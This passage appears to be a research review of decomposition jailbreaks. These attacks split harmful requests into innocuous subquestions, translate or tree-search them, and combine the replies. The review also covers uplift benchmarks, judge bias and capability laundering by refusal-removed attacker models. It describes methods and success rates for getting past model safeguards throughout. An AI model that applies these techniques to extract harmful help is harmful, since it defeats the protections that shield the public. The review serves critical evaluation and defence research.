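The same comparison included CS-DJ, an earlier attack that also splits a request and writes the parts on images, but surrounds them with distracting photographs. CS-DJ succeeded on 15% of requests to GPT-5.2, 23.5% to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35% to Gemini 3 Pro. Both splitting methods succeeded much less often than the strongest attack, EvoSynth, which uses several models to write new attack programs and improve them based on the target's replies. EvoSynth succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 74% to Claude Haiku 4.5.

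Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on some of the stronger models released since. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with h4rm3l, a tool that applies ready-made transformations to a prompt. At least four of five judges called the reply harmful in 80 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Attacks that adapted to the model's replies did considerably better. DrAttack is partly adaptive, because it splits sentences in a fixed way but its synonym search responds to failure. Its success rate on these models could therefore be well above h4rm3l's.

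## Experiments that count harmful answers

Other experiments ask the target model complete subquestions and combine its replies in a separate step, so the judge grades a text that can include material the target model never supplied. Four groups published such attacks in 2025, with success rates as high as 99%.

### Three subquestions in six languages

In *SPEAK EASY*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate a user with no technical skill who asks follow-up questions and switches languages, both common in logs of real chatbot use. Their attack shows the target model examples of ordinary tasks broken into steps and asks it to break the harmful request into three subquestions. The attack then asks each subquestion in English, Chinese, Ukrainian, Turkish, Zulu and Thai, translates the 18 replies into English, and combines the best reply to each subquestion.

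Two small models select the replies, one for clear steps ("actionable") and the other for relevant detail ("informative"). Chan and colleagues chose these qualities after 20 people rated the harmfulness of 160 variants of ten harmful replies. Informativeness predicted the ratings best, followed by actionability, while coherence and brevity hardly mattered.

The same two qualities make up HarmScore, the paper's alternative to a yes-or-no verdict. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply has an actionability score $a$ and an informativeness score $i$, each between 0 and 1, and

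$$\text{HarmScore} = \sqrt{a \times i}$$

A reply with clear steps (0.9) but little relevant detail (0.4) scores 0.6. A reply that entirely lacks either quality scores 0.

The researchers tested the attack on 1,620 requests from four public sets: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and MedSafetyBench. GPT-4o was one of three target models and the judge. On GPT-4o, the average attack success rate rose from 9% with plain requests to 56% with the attack, and the HarmScore rose from 0.18 to 0.76. The success rate rose by 30 percentage points on Qwen2-72B and 23 on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers also applied TAP, an existing jailbreak that rewrites prompts, to the subquestions, the success rate passed 90% on every set for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

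Most of the gain came from splitting requests. On HarmBench, GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 11.5% of requests when the attack only translated them, 43% when it split them but used only English, and 56% when it did both. Going from three subquestions to five raised the success rate to 69% but lowered HarmScore from 0.78 to 0.73, perhaps because the extra replies contained irrelevant material.

### One model in three roles

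Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, used three copies of the same safety-trained model. One split the request into subquestions (ten in the paper's worked examples), the second answered them, and the third combined the answers. The results therefore can't be attributed to a helper model without safety training.

The experiment used the 520 AdvBench requests and six target models, and another model, Mixtral-8x7B, judged the results. Success rates ranged from 78% to 95%, compared with 4–26% for plain requests. The attack beat four known jailbreaks on five of the models. On the sixth, Mistral-Nemo-12B, it tied at 93% with DAN, a widely shared prompt that tells the model to play a character without rules. Five repeat runs gave similar rates, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 percentage points.

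It is much less clear that splitting the request caused the success. The copy of the guarded model that combines the answers into the final text also receives the whole original request. In the worked examples, the answers to the subquestions are bland and factual, and the harmful detail first appears in the combined version. Srivastav and Zhang acknowledge that the combiner reinterprets the answers rather than simply joining them.

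A useful control would give the combiner the same role and the original request, but no answers. The paper reports no such test. Yang and colleagues ran a similar control for Jigsaw Puzzles and found that on GPT-4 Turbo the opening instructions accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. If the same is true here, much of the 78–95% measures how readily these models write harmful text when told they are combining research notes. An output filter could also catch the final text.

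### Choosing each subquestion from earlier answers

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) presented the Knowledge Decomposition Attack in *Exploiting Task-Level Vulnerabilities*. The attack combines the replies to several planned queries. It doesn't depend on any particular wording, so training a model to refuse known jailbreak prompts does less to stop it. The researchers report a success rate about 10% higher than the best earlier attacks and more detailed answers, though combining several replies usually adds detail whether or not it is correct. They also used the method to generate tasks at different levels of risk for testing defences.

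Planning the subquestions in advance requires the attacker to know the subject well enough to choose them, and a single refusal can ruin the plan. *The Trojan Knowledge* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix both weaknesses with its Correlated Knowledge Attack Agent, or CKA-Agent, which writes each subquestion after reading the earlier answers. If the model refuses one subquestion, the agent can try a different one.

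The attacker model is Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed. It writes one subquestion when the next step is clear and up to three when it isn't. It then scores each reply for relevance and new information, penalises refusals, and continues from the best reply, up to five subquestions deep. At the end of the path it writes a full answer, and a judge model decides whether this meets the original request. If it doesn't, the attack lowers the scores along that path and starts again from another branch, for up to five rounds. The search favours branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, a rule taken from game-playing programs.

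Wei and colleagues chose 288 requests that need specialist knowledge, 126 from HarmBench and 162 from StrongREJECT, both public sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the results into refusals, empty answers, partial successes and full successes, and the rates below count only full successes. CKA-Agent succeeded on 96–98% of the HarmBench requests and 95–99% of the StrongREJECT requests. PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting a single prompt, succeeded on 91% of the HarmBench requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 3% with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training made it very good at refusing disguised requests but gave it almost no protection against split ones.

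The attack still worked when the researchers sent the target model each subquestion along with all the previous questions and answers on that branch. The HarmBench rate was 79% for GPT-oss-120B and 89–96% for the other three models.

The table gives the main rates. Newer models have superseded every target model in it, and the six that Srivastav and Zhang tested were at least a year old when their paper appeared.

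| Attack | Published | Requests | Target model | Plain request | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak Easy | 2025 | Four sets | GPT-4o | 9% | 56% |
| Three roles | July 2025 | AdvBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 95% |
| Three roles | July 2025 | AdvBench | Mistral-7B | 18% | 95% |
| Three roles | July 2025 | AdvBench | Gemma-2-9B | 4% | 94% |
| Three roles | July 2025 | AdvBench | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 26% | 93% |
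| Three roles | July 2025 | AdvBench | LLaVA-7B | 22% | 86% |
| Three roles | July 2025 | AdvBench | Vicuna-7B | 7% | 78% |
| CKA-Agent | December 2025 | HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 97% |
| CKA-Agent | December 2025 | HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 97% |
| CKA-Agent | December 2025 | HarmBench | GPT-oss-120B | 5% | 98% |
| CKA-Agent | December 2025 | HarmBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 96% |

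The studies used different requests, judges and rules for counting a success, so the last column does not show that CKA-Agent is nearly twice as effective as Speak Easy.

### How many attempts an attack gets

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both do so accurately. Retries often break the first condition. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method took the best of 392 replies to each request and the old one got a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is

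$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

Repeating a request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also examines how the choice of attempts and the way their results are combined change the conclusions researchers draw from a single benchmark.

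The attacks in the table get different numbers of chances. Srivastav and Zhang's system produces one combined answer per request. Speak Easy also produces one, but picks each part from six replies. CKA-Agent can produce up to five and stops at the first one its judge approves. Its first round alone typically reached 80–95%, so retries don't explain most of its success.

A bigger problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash both decides when CKA-Agent can stop and grades the final result. If a judge wrongly approves one bad answer in ten, an attack that submits five bad answers has a 41% chance of getting one approved, and the search ends on that answer.

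Wei and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because they had other models grade the results and also ran Srivastav and Zhang's three-role method on the same targets, with Qwen3 as the attacker model. The three-role method has no judge in its loop. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Flash as the grader, CKA-Agent's HarmBench rates fell by 4 to 11 points and the three-role method's by 2 to 6. CKA-Agent came first under every grader, but its lead over the three-role method shrank from 15–21 points with Flash to 12–17 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 6–9 with GPT-5 mini.

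### What the judge rewards

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look more vulnerable. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 50% on both models. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, the figures are 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet the models appear to be 14 points apart.

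This can also happen when researchers compare two attacks on one model. Combined answers tend to be long and on topic even when they are useless, so a judge may wrongly pass them more often than it passes failed jailbreaks.

Srivastav and Zhang used a particularly lenient judge, whose instructions count a reply as a success if it addresses the request in any way, including through an educational explanation with disclaimers. A reply fails only if it refuses or is completely unrelated. An essay combining ten harmless facts about a dangerous subject would pass. The 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore reflects how often the system avoided a refusal more than how often it produced something dangerous.

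HarmScore is stricter about content, but it is designed to prioritize relevance over correctness. A reply that gave the guest of honour the wrong Saturday and detailed directions to the wrong hall could score well for both actionability and informativeness.

Chan and colleagues compared their measures with 27 graduate students' judgments of 360 replies. HarmScore and the GPT-4o judge each correlated with the students' judgments at about 0.73, compared with 0.64 for HarmBench's own classifier. HarmScore's correlation was highest on chemical requests (0.88) and lowest on misinformation (0.42), where the user usually wants a piece of writing rather than a set of steps. But the students judged whether a reply looked harmful, so agreement with them doesn't show that any of the instructions would work.

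The HarmScore result is also somewhat circular, because the attack picks replies for the same two qualities that the score measures. The effect seems small, since HarmScore fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 when the researchers picked replies at random.

Wei and colleagues asked ten doctoral researchers in electrical engineering and computer science to grade 40 results. Five worked without help, and their grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the judge's. The other five could read the judge's reasoning, and their grades had a correlation of 0.90. Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people who have the relevant knowledge. But the second group may have deferred to the judge, since they lacked expertise in chemistry and biology and had no independent way to check its reasoning.

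Choosing a better judge has limited benefit, because a judge that does well on one collection of replies can do worse on another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several automated judges with human ratings and found that JADES performed best overall, with the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges also doing well. But HarmBench's classifier had been the weakest of the three measures in Chan and colleagues' test.

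*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* gives two target models the same subquestions. Four judge models then choose the combined answer that would give an attacker more practical help, without being told which target produced it. This ranks the targets without having to define a harmful answer, but the winning answer could still be useless.

### Who supplied the answer

A model would answer some requests in these test sets without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which anyone could find with a web search. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

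Other requests are harmful but easy for an unguarded model to answer. Wei and colleagues had Qwen3, their attacker model, answer the 126 HarmBench requests without help, and the judge gave it full marks on 98, or 78%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash answering subquestions, the total rose to 122, or 97%, an uplift of 19 percentage points. That uplift may be too high, because CKA-Agent had up to five tries at each request and Qwen3 may have had only one when it worked alone.

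The comparison is worse for Srivastav and Zhang's method. When Wei and colleagues ran it with Qwen3 as the attacker model, it succeeded on 76–82% of the HarmBench requests. Qwen3 scored 78% with no target model, so the attack added almost nothing on these requests. The attack's success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 was more than twenty times PAIR's, but given Qwen3's score alone, this is weak evidence of a serious failure of Haiku's safeguards.

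Wei and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the target model supplied real knowledge to CKA-Agent. They inspected 50 attacks and found that Qwen3's final answers introduced no concepts from outside the recorded exchanges, although Qwen3 may already have known much of the material. They also had a much weaker model, an 8B version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed, write the final answers. It succeeded on 38% of requests without the record of the attack and 78% with it. Some of this gain may have come from Qwen3, which chose and worded the subquestions in the record.

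Speak Easy avoids this problem because the target model both writes and answers the subquestions. The attack only translates, selects and joins the replies, so the content comes from the target. It is still uncertain whether the content is correct and whether the user could have found it elsewhere.

HarmBench can now measure little of what a target model adds. Qwen3 failed on only 28 of the 126 requests by itself, and CKA-Agent succeeded on 26 or 27 of those 28 with every target model, from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more capable target could hardly have raised the score, which is one reason researchers have written harder tests.

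## Experiments that measure help beyond what a weak model can do

Suppose a hundred guests of honour each know that their party is on one of four Saturdays. About 25 of them would guess the right date. If 60 can name it after questioning their assistants, the assistants account for only about 35 of those correct answers.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, call this difference uplift:

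$$\text{uplift} = P(W \text{ succeeds with help from } S) - P(W \text{ succeeds alone})$$

Here $W$ is the attacker's own weak model, which has no safeguards, and $S$ is the safeguarded target model. Measuring uplift requires tasks that $W$ usually fails, which rules out most of HarmBench.

### What counts as working alone

A weak model may do better when it can plan, answer several subquestions and then reconsider than when it has to reply at once. Comparing a six-step attack with the weak model's single reply would therefore attribute the benefit of the extra steps to the target model. In a fairer baseline, the weak model follows the same procedure but answers the subquestions itself, so only the source of the answers changes.

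Russinovich and colleagues also check that the strong model can do the task when it isn't told to refuse. If it can't, a failed attack isn't evidence about its safeguards. They criticise the Knowledge Decomposition Attack study for not showing that the target model let anyone do something they couldn't otherwise, and point out that the model doing the splitting may have been as capable as the target. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a similar baseline, in which a weak model that never refuses still fails the undivided tasks.

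The same uplift can mean different things depending on how much room the weak model had to improve. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of the gap between a weak model and an unrestricted frontier model an attack closes. Training an open-weight model on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry prompts closed about 40% of the gap on hazardous chemistry tasks. That attack doesn't split up requests, but the measure would suit decomposition attacks too. For example, help that raises a weak model's score from 30% to 45% closes a quarter of the gap if the unrestricted model scores 90%, but three quarters if it scores 50%.

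### Belief before and after an attack

For each question, Glukhov and colleagues recorded how confident the attacker model was in the right answer before the attack, as a baseline, and again afterwards. They then applied their leakage measure to the two numbers.

The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the filter model Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. They put the same filter around the target, Llama 3.1 70B, to block any of these questions asked outright. Of the two attacker models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, only the Llama model had safety training.

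The researchers first gave the attacker model a question and recorded its probabilities for the four answer letters. The model then ran the looped attack, with two rounds of three subquestions. Afterward, the researchers gave it the original question again, along with its record of the replies, and recorded the probabilities a second time. They ran the attack five times per question and skipped questions on which the model initially gave one answer nearly all the probability. For comparison, they adapted the jailbreak PAIR to the same questions.

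The table gives the average leak in nats. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two attacks were equally good.

| Attacker model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

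An attacker that started at a probability of 0.25 would have to end at about 0.81 to produce a leak of 0.95 nats, and at about 0.55 to produce 0.43. The gap between these two leaks is the widest in the table, but with four comparisons, its p-value of 0.034 is fairly weak evidence. The chemistry result for Mistral-7B isn't significant, since chance would produce a gap that size about a third of the time. The gaps for Llama 3.1 8B are smaller, but the evidence for them is much stronger.

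Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR did worse because it has to find one prompt that both passes the filter and gets a clear answer to the question. Those aims conflict when the filter blocks the question itself. A decomposition attack can gain a little from every reply. This explanation is plausible, but it also implies that the experiment's design put jailbreaks at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the target's own filter to choose the questions.

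The average leak can also be positive when the asker has learned nothing. Suppose the guest of honour, instead of asking the assistant, picks one of the four Saturdays at random and becomes certain of it. One time in four she is right, and the leak is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The other three times her belief in the true date falls to zero, and the leak is zero too because the measure multiplies by the final belief. Her average leak is 0.35 nats, which is higher than three of the eight averages in the table.

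A positive average doesn't prove that the target supplied any knowledge. Reading six confident paragraphs might make a small model surer of some answer whether or not the paragraphs are any good. A run in which the attacker model answered its own subquestions would separate this effect from the target's contribution, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The 0.95 in biology is far above the average a model would get by starting with even beliefs and becoming certain of a random answer, so the target's answers probably did help there. It's harder to be sure about the 0.38 in chemistry.

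The choice of WMDP limits the result further. Brown and colleagues put its questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing, so an attacker using those models could have asked the questions directly. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, the added filter was the only obstacle. The results therefore show that an attacker can get knowledge past a filter of that kind, but not that splitting a question can extract information a model has been trained to withhold.

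### Dividing the work between two models

Jones and colleagues tested whether a pair of models could make something that neither could make alone. The guarded model did the hard but harmless part. In some tests a person had decided in advance how to split the work, and in others the weak model produced the split.

In the main human-split test, the goal was a program that did a specified job and contained a specified security flaw. A Claude 3 model wrote an ordinary program, and a weak open-weight model then altered it. The 300 tasks paired each of 100 programming problems with three flaws. GPT-4 judged whether each program did its job and whether it contained the flaw.

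The single-model control split the job the same way but used one model for both parts. If splitting alone explained the gain, this control would also improve.

| Weak model | Alone, one reply | Alone, same split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

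Claude 3 Opus scored zero alone, with or without the split, because it almost always refused. In the paper's best-known result, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together reached 43%, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The control rules out the split as the explanation for the pair's higher score. Two of the weak models did worse when they had to write a clean program first and then edit it.

However, 40 points is a high estimate of how much Claude 3 Opus helped an attacker. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size of Llama 2 70B, succeeded on 24% of the tasks without help. Llama 2's low score may partly reflect its training to refuse. Anyone who can download Llama 2 70B can also download the other weak models, so the sensible baseline is the best of them, Mixtral at 25%. The best pair reached 50%, an uplift of about 24 points. Mixtral gained only six points from Opus, which could be due to chance.

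In a second test where humans split the task, DALL-E 3 produced an ordinary picture and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, edited it to make it explicit. The pair succeeded on 14%, 30% and 54% of three sets of 100 prompts, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the best single-model results. The researchers graded the pictures themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each was made, so the result doesn't depend on a model as judge.

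The automated test used 130 hacking tasks. Mixtral, the weak model, attempted each one after reading solutions to three similar harmless tasks from Claude 3 Opus, the guarded model. It solved 28 tasks (21.5%) with this help and 14 (10.8%) alone. In a control where Mixtral solved the three harmless tasks itself, it solved only 11 of the 130 (8.5%), so the practice tasks helped only when the stronger model solved them.

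The automated gain of 11 points is much smaller than the largest gain in the human-split test, but the two tests used different tasks and measures of success, so we can't use them to tell how much better a person is at splitting requests.

The control also changes how to read the results for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the guarded models, which didn't always refuse. Haiku solved 3.8% of the hacking tasks in one reply, 10.8% when given its own solutions to study, and 13.1% when given Opus's. Opus therefore added about two points at most, well within the margin of error, rather than the nine points suggested by a comparison without the control.

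Jones and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They counted a programming or hacking attempt as a success if GPT-4 judged that the code would work. They thought having experts label all 12,000 outputs of the programming test would cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to assess the code without a model's help. The programming and hacking tasks were also synthetic, written by Claude 3 Opus. That model was usually the best helper in the experiments, so the tasks may have favored it.

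They also tried only fairly weak jailbreaks, and suspected that stronger ones would have worked on some of the tasks. They argue that real attackers have limited skill, so combining models will remain useful if jailbreaks become too expensive or stop working. That is a reasonable argument about the future, but it doesn't show which method would have served an attacker better in 2024. Brown and colleagues add that newer guarded models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the paper's example tasks, so an attacker with access to those models wouldn't need to split the tasks.

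### Questions that are both hard and refused

Brown and colleagues tried to fix these problems by choosing the questions more carefully. They call their method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, or BSD, and it accepts a question only if:

- weak models can't answer it;
- strong models with safety training refuse it;
- strong models without safety training can answer it.

The last condition ensures that the target has something to give. Without it, a set of impossible questions would make every target look safe.

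The researchers built the set by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful. Several strong models without safeguards then answered each new question, and the researchers kept those on which all the models agreed. Of these, they kept only the ones that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. Finally, they tested the remaining questions on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, and kept a question only if at least four out of five attempts were wrong.

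| Step | Biology questions left |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-4.1 | 4,800 |
| Strong models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models usually fail | 50 |

An appendix gives a different count, with 7,500 candidates over three rounds and 57 left after filtering. The researchers then removed seven near-duplicates. By either count, about one candidate in a hundred made it into the final set.

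The weak-model test discarded 96% of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. If the weak models had only been guessing, most of those questions would have survived, because five random guesses at a four-option question include at least four wrong answers about 63% of the time. The weak models evidently knew enough to answer a large share of the refused questions, and refusing those ones protected very little.

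Outside biology, the researchers found no questions that were both hard and refused among difficult mathematics problems or the usual jailbreak requests. They made 15 cybersecurity questions, but decomposition gave less uplift on these than in biology, partly because the target models refused fewer of them to begin with.

### Decomposition compared with jailbreaks

In the main experiment, each attack could query the target up to twelve times per question. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer from the replies. The competing methods were PAIR, Crescendo and two other jailbreaks.

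A 2026 revision of the paper includes GPT-5 as a target. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best jailbreak. Basic decomposition, with no special training for the model that does the splitting, reached 45.3%.

The uplift is the attacker's gain over what it could do without GPT-5. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subquestions, answered them and picked the final option itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, depending on the number of subquestions. The attack using GPT-5 scored 45.3%, so GPT-5 added about 12 to 18 points. The rise from GPT-5's direct score of 1.3% overstates the uplift. That score was low because GPT-5 refused, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

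The best jailbreak scores 18.7% on GPT-5, below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because refusals count as wrong there too. A sensible attacker would guess whenever GPT-5 refused, which would raise the score to 39% if all the failures were refusals. Decomposition already benefits from guessing, since Qwen2.5-7B always picks an option at the end. If the jailbreak could also guess, decomposition would still beat it by between 6 and 27 points, depending on how many of the jailbreak's failures were refusals.

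The 2025 version of the paper covers six older targets. The jailbreak column gives the most successful of the four on each one.

| Target model | Best jailbreak | Basic decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| o3 | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Basic decomposition scored lower than the best jailbreak on every target. This comparison is demanding because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which of the four jailbreaks to use. No single jailbreak was best on every target, and Crescendo scored 86% on o3-mini but only 21% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the researchers trained the splitting model for the task, decomposition beat the best jailbreak on GPT-4o (74.0%) and o3 (68.8%). The paper also describes decomposition as the strongest attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet,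 but its table puts the trained version at 46.0%, slightly below the best jailbreak.

Uplift over Qwen2.5-7B's own score ranges from about 10 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 50 with o3-mini. But o3-mini routinely answered these questions when asked directly, so an attacker could have gotten much of that help without splitting them.

In the revised results, jailbreaks still outperform decomposition on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brown and colleagues explain that safeguards differ in how well they catch jailbreak prompts. Decomposition has the advantage when safeguards catch these prompts well, because each subquestion looks ordinary. Otherwise, the jailbreak gets through and the strong model answers the whole question itself.

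A jailbreak's score is roughly the share of questions it gets the target to answer, multiplied by the target's accuracy on those questions. If the target is 90% accurate, a jailbreak that works on 70% of questions scores 63%, and one that works on 20% scores 18%. In a decomposition attack, the target answers most of the subquestions, but a 7B model then has to combine the answers into a final one. This lowers accuracy somewhat on every target, so the attack outscores jailbreaks only on targets where they often fail.

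Jailbreaks can reduce accuracy too. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the loss as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when a jailbreak succeeds:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 25%. The tax excludes failed jailbreaks, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the tax averaged 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting. When the tax is this low, the case for decomposition over jailbreaks depends almost entirely on whether the safeguards stop the jailbreak.

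The way Brown and colleagues adapted the jailbreaks probably lowered the jailbreaks' scores. PAIR, Crescendo and one of the other methods disguised only the question and left the four answer options in their original wording, so a target that didn't recognise the disguised question could still refuse because of the options. A real attacker using a jailbreak would disguise the options too, or ask an open question without any. In decomposition, the splitting model decides how to word the options and which to include in its subquestions, though it may include all of them.

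### The limits of fifty multiple-choice questions

The four answer options also make decomposition easier. The model that writes the subquestions sees them before it starts, so it can ask about each one and rule out those that don't fit. Someone planning a real project doesn't start with a list that is certain to include the right answer. Coming up with the candidates may be the hardest part, and BSD doesn't test it.

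Multiple-choice questions can also give their answers away. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. A small model answered 172 questions correctly in every ordering of the options, and it still got 39 of them right in every ordering without seeing the question. BSD's questions are rewritten from WMDP's, so they might have inherited such clues, but the weak-model test should have removed many of the questions that could be answered using those clues. Qwen2.5-7B's score of around 30% is a safer baseline than the 25% expected from random guessing.

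A bigger concern is that nobody with the relevant expertise checked the answers. An answer counts as correct because several strong models agreed on it. Their mistakes aren't independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Two models that each pick one of three wrong options at random will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement than that among real models, and the correlation was stronger between more accurate models, which are the kind Brown and colleagues used. If the strong models all make the same mistake, the answer key will contain it. A target model that makes the same mistake will pass it on to the attacker, and the benchmark will count the attacker's wrong answer as uplift.

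In support of the BSD questions, Brown and colleagues compared ten models that rarely refuse. BSD scores closely followed general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. This is good evidence that the BSD questions are difficult, but weaker evidence that their answers are right. If the answer key is whatever strong models agree on, strong models will score well even where the key is wrong.

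The sample of 50 questions is also small, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Repeating the attacks reduces the randomness in the replies but doesn't make the questions more representative. The gap on GPT-5 between 18.7% and 45.3% is about 13 questions, which is too large to be explained by chance. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak leads the trained version of decomposition by less than one question.

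In a test with Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the target, accuracy rose steadily with the number of subquestions. When Mixtral answered the subquestions itself, adding more made no difference. This contrast doesn't depend much on the exact scores. As in Jones and colleagues' control, the gain came from the strong model's answers, not from the splitting. On WMDP questions, which strong models answer willingly, splitting gave lower accuracy than asking directly, which is further evidence that splitting doesn't by itself improve reasoning.

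Uplift still depends on which weak model provides the baseline. The researchers selected BSD's questions to be hard for Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73% on the biology questions both by itself and with GPT-5's help.

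## Experiments on agents and multi-step computer tasks

In a practical computer task, the attacker model doesn't get a list of possible answers, and a program can check whether it completed the task. Russinovich and colleagues used hacking tasks of this kind, in a sealed test environment, for their September 2026 study of capability laundering. In capability laundering, a local attacker model consults a stronger target model when it gets stuck.

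### Keeping the goal away from the target model

The main attacker model was Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model with its refusals removed. It did better than the three other attacker models the researchers tried. The target was either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Only Gemma received the task and could act in the test environment. In each round, it could question the target before running a command or submitting an answer. Each question went to a fresh session of the target, which could spend up to ten minutes on it and run its own code to check a calculation.

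The tasks came from two public suites. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string, and the attacker model passes only if it submits exactly that string. BountyBench uses real software projects with known security flaws. The attacker model must write an exploit that works on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one. The researchers could score 43 tasks in each suite.

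The researchers ran the tasks under four conditions:

- **Target alone:** the target model gets the whole task, with only its provider's usual safeguards.
- **Target with a policy prompt:** the target model gets the whole task, along with instructions from the researchers to refuse offensive hacking.
- **Attacker model alone:** Gemma gets the task and some supporting software, but can't ask for help.
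- **Attacker model with help:** Gemma has the same software and can question the target, which receives the policy prompt both before and after every question.

The supporting software kept notes for Gemma, repaired badly formed commands and interrupted it when it repeated itself.

A condition counted as solving a task if any of up to three attempts worked. A task was eligible for the final comparison only if the target solved it alone, the target refused it under the policy prompt, and Gemma failed it alone. The researchers fixed the list of eligible tasks before they let Gemma ask for help. Their measure of uplift is

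$$\text{uplift rate} = \frac{\text{eligible tasks solved with help}}{\text{eligible tasks}}$$

### What the eligibility rule does to the percentages

The table gives Gemma's results. The last column divides the tasks solved with help by all 43 tasks in the suite.

| Suite | Target | Target alone | Eligible tasks | Solved with help | Uplift rate | Share of suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | GPT-5.5 | 32 | 14 | 8 | 57% | 19% |
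| CyBench | Opus 4.8 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 16% |
| BountyBench | GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 3 | 33% | 7% |
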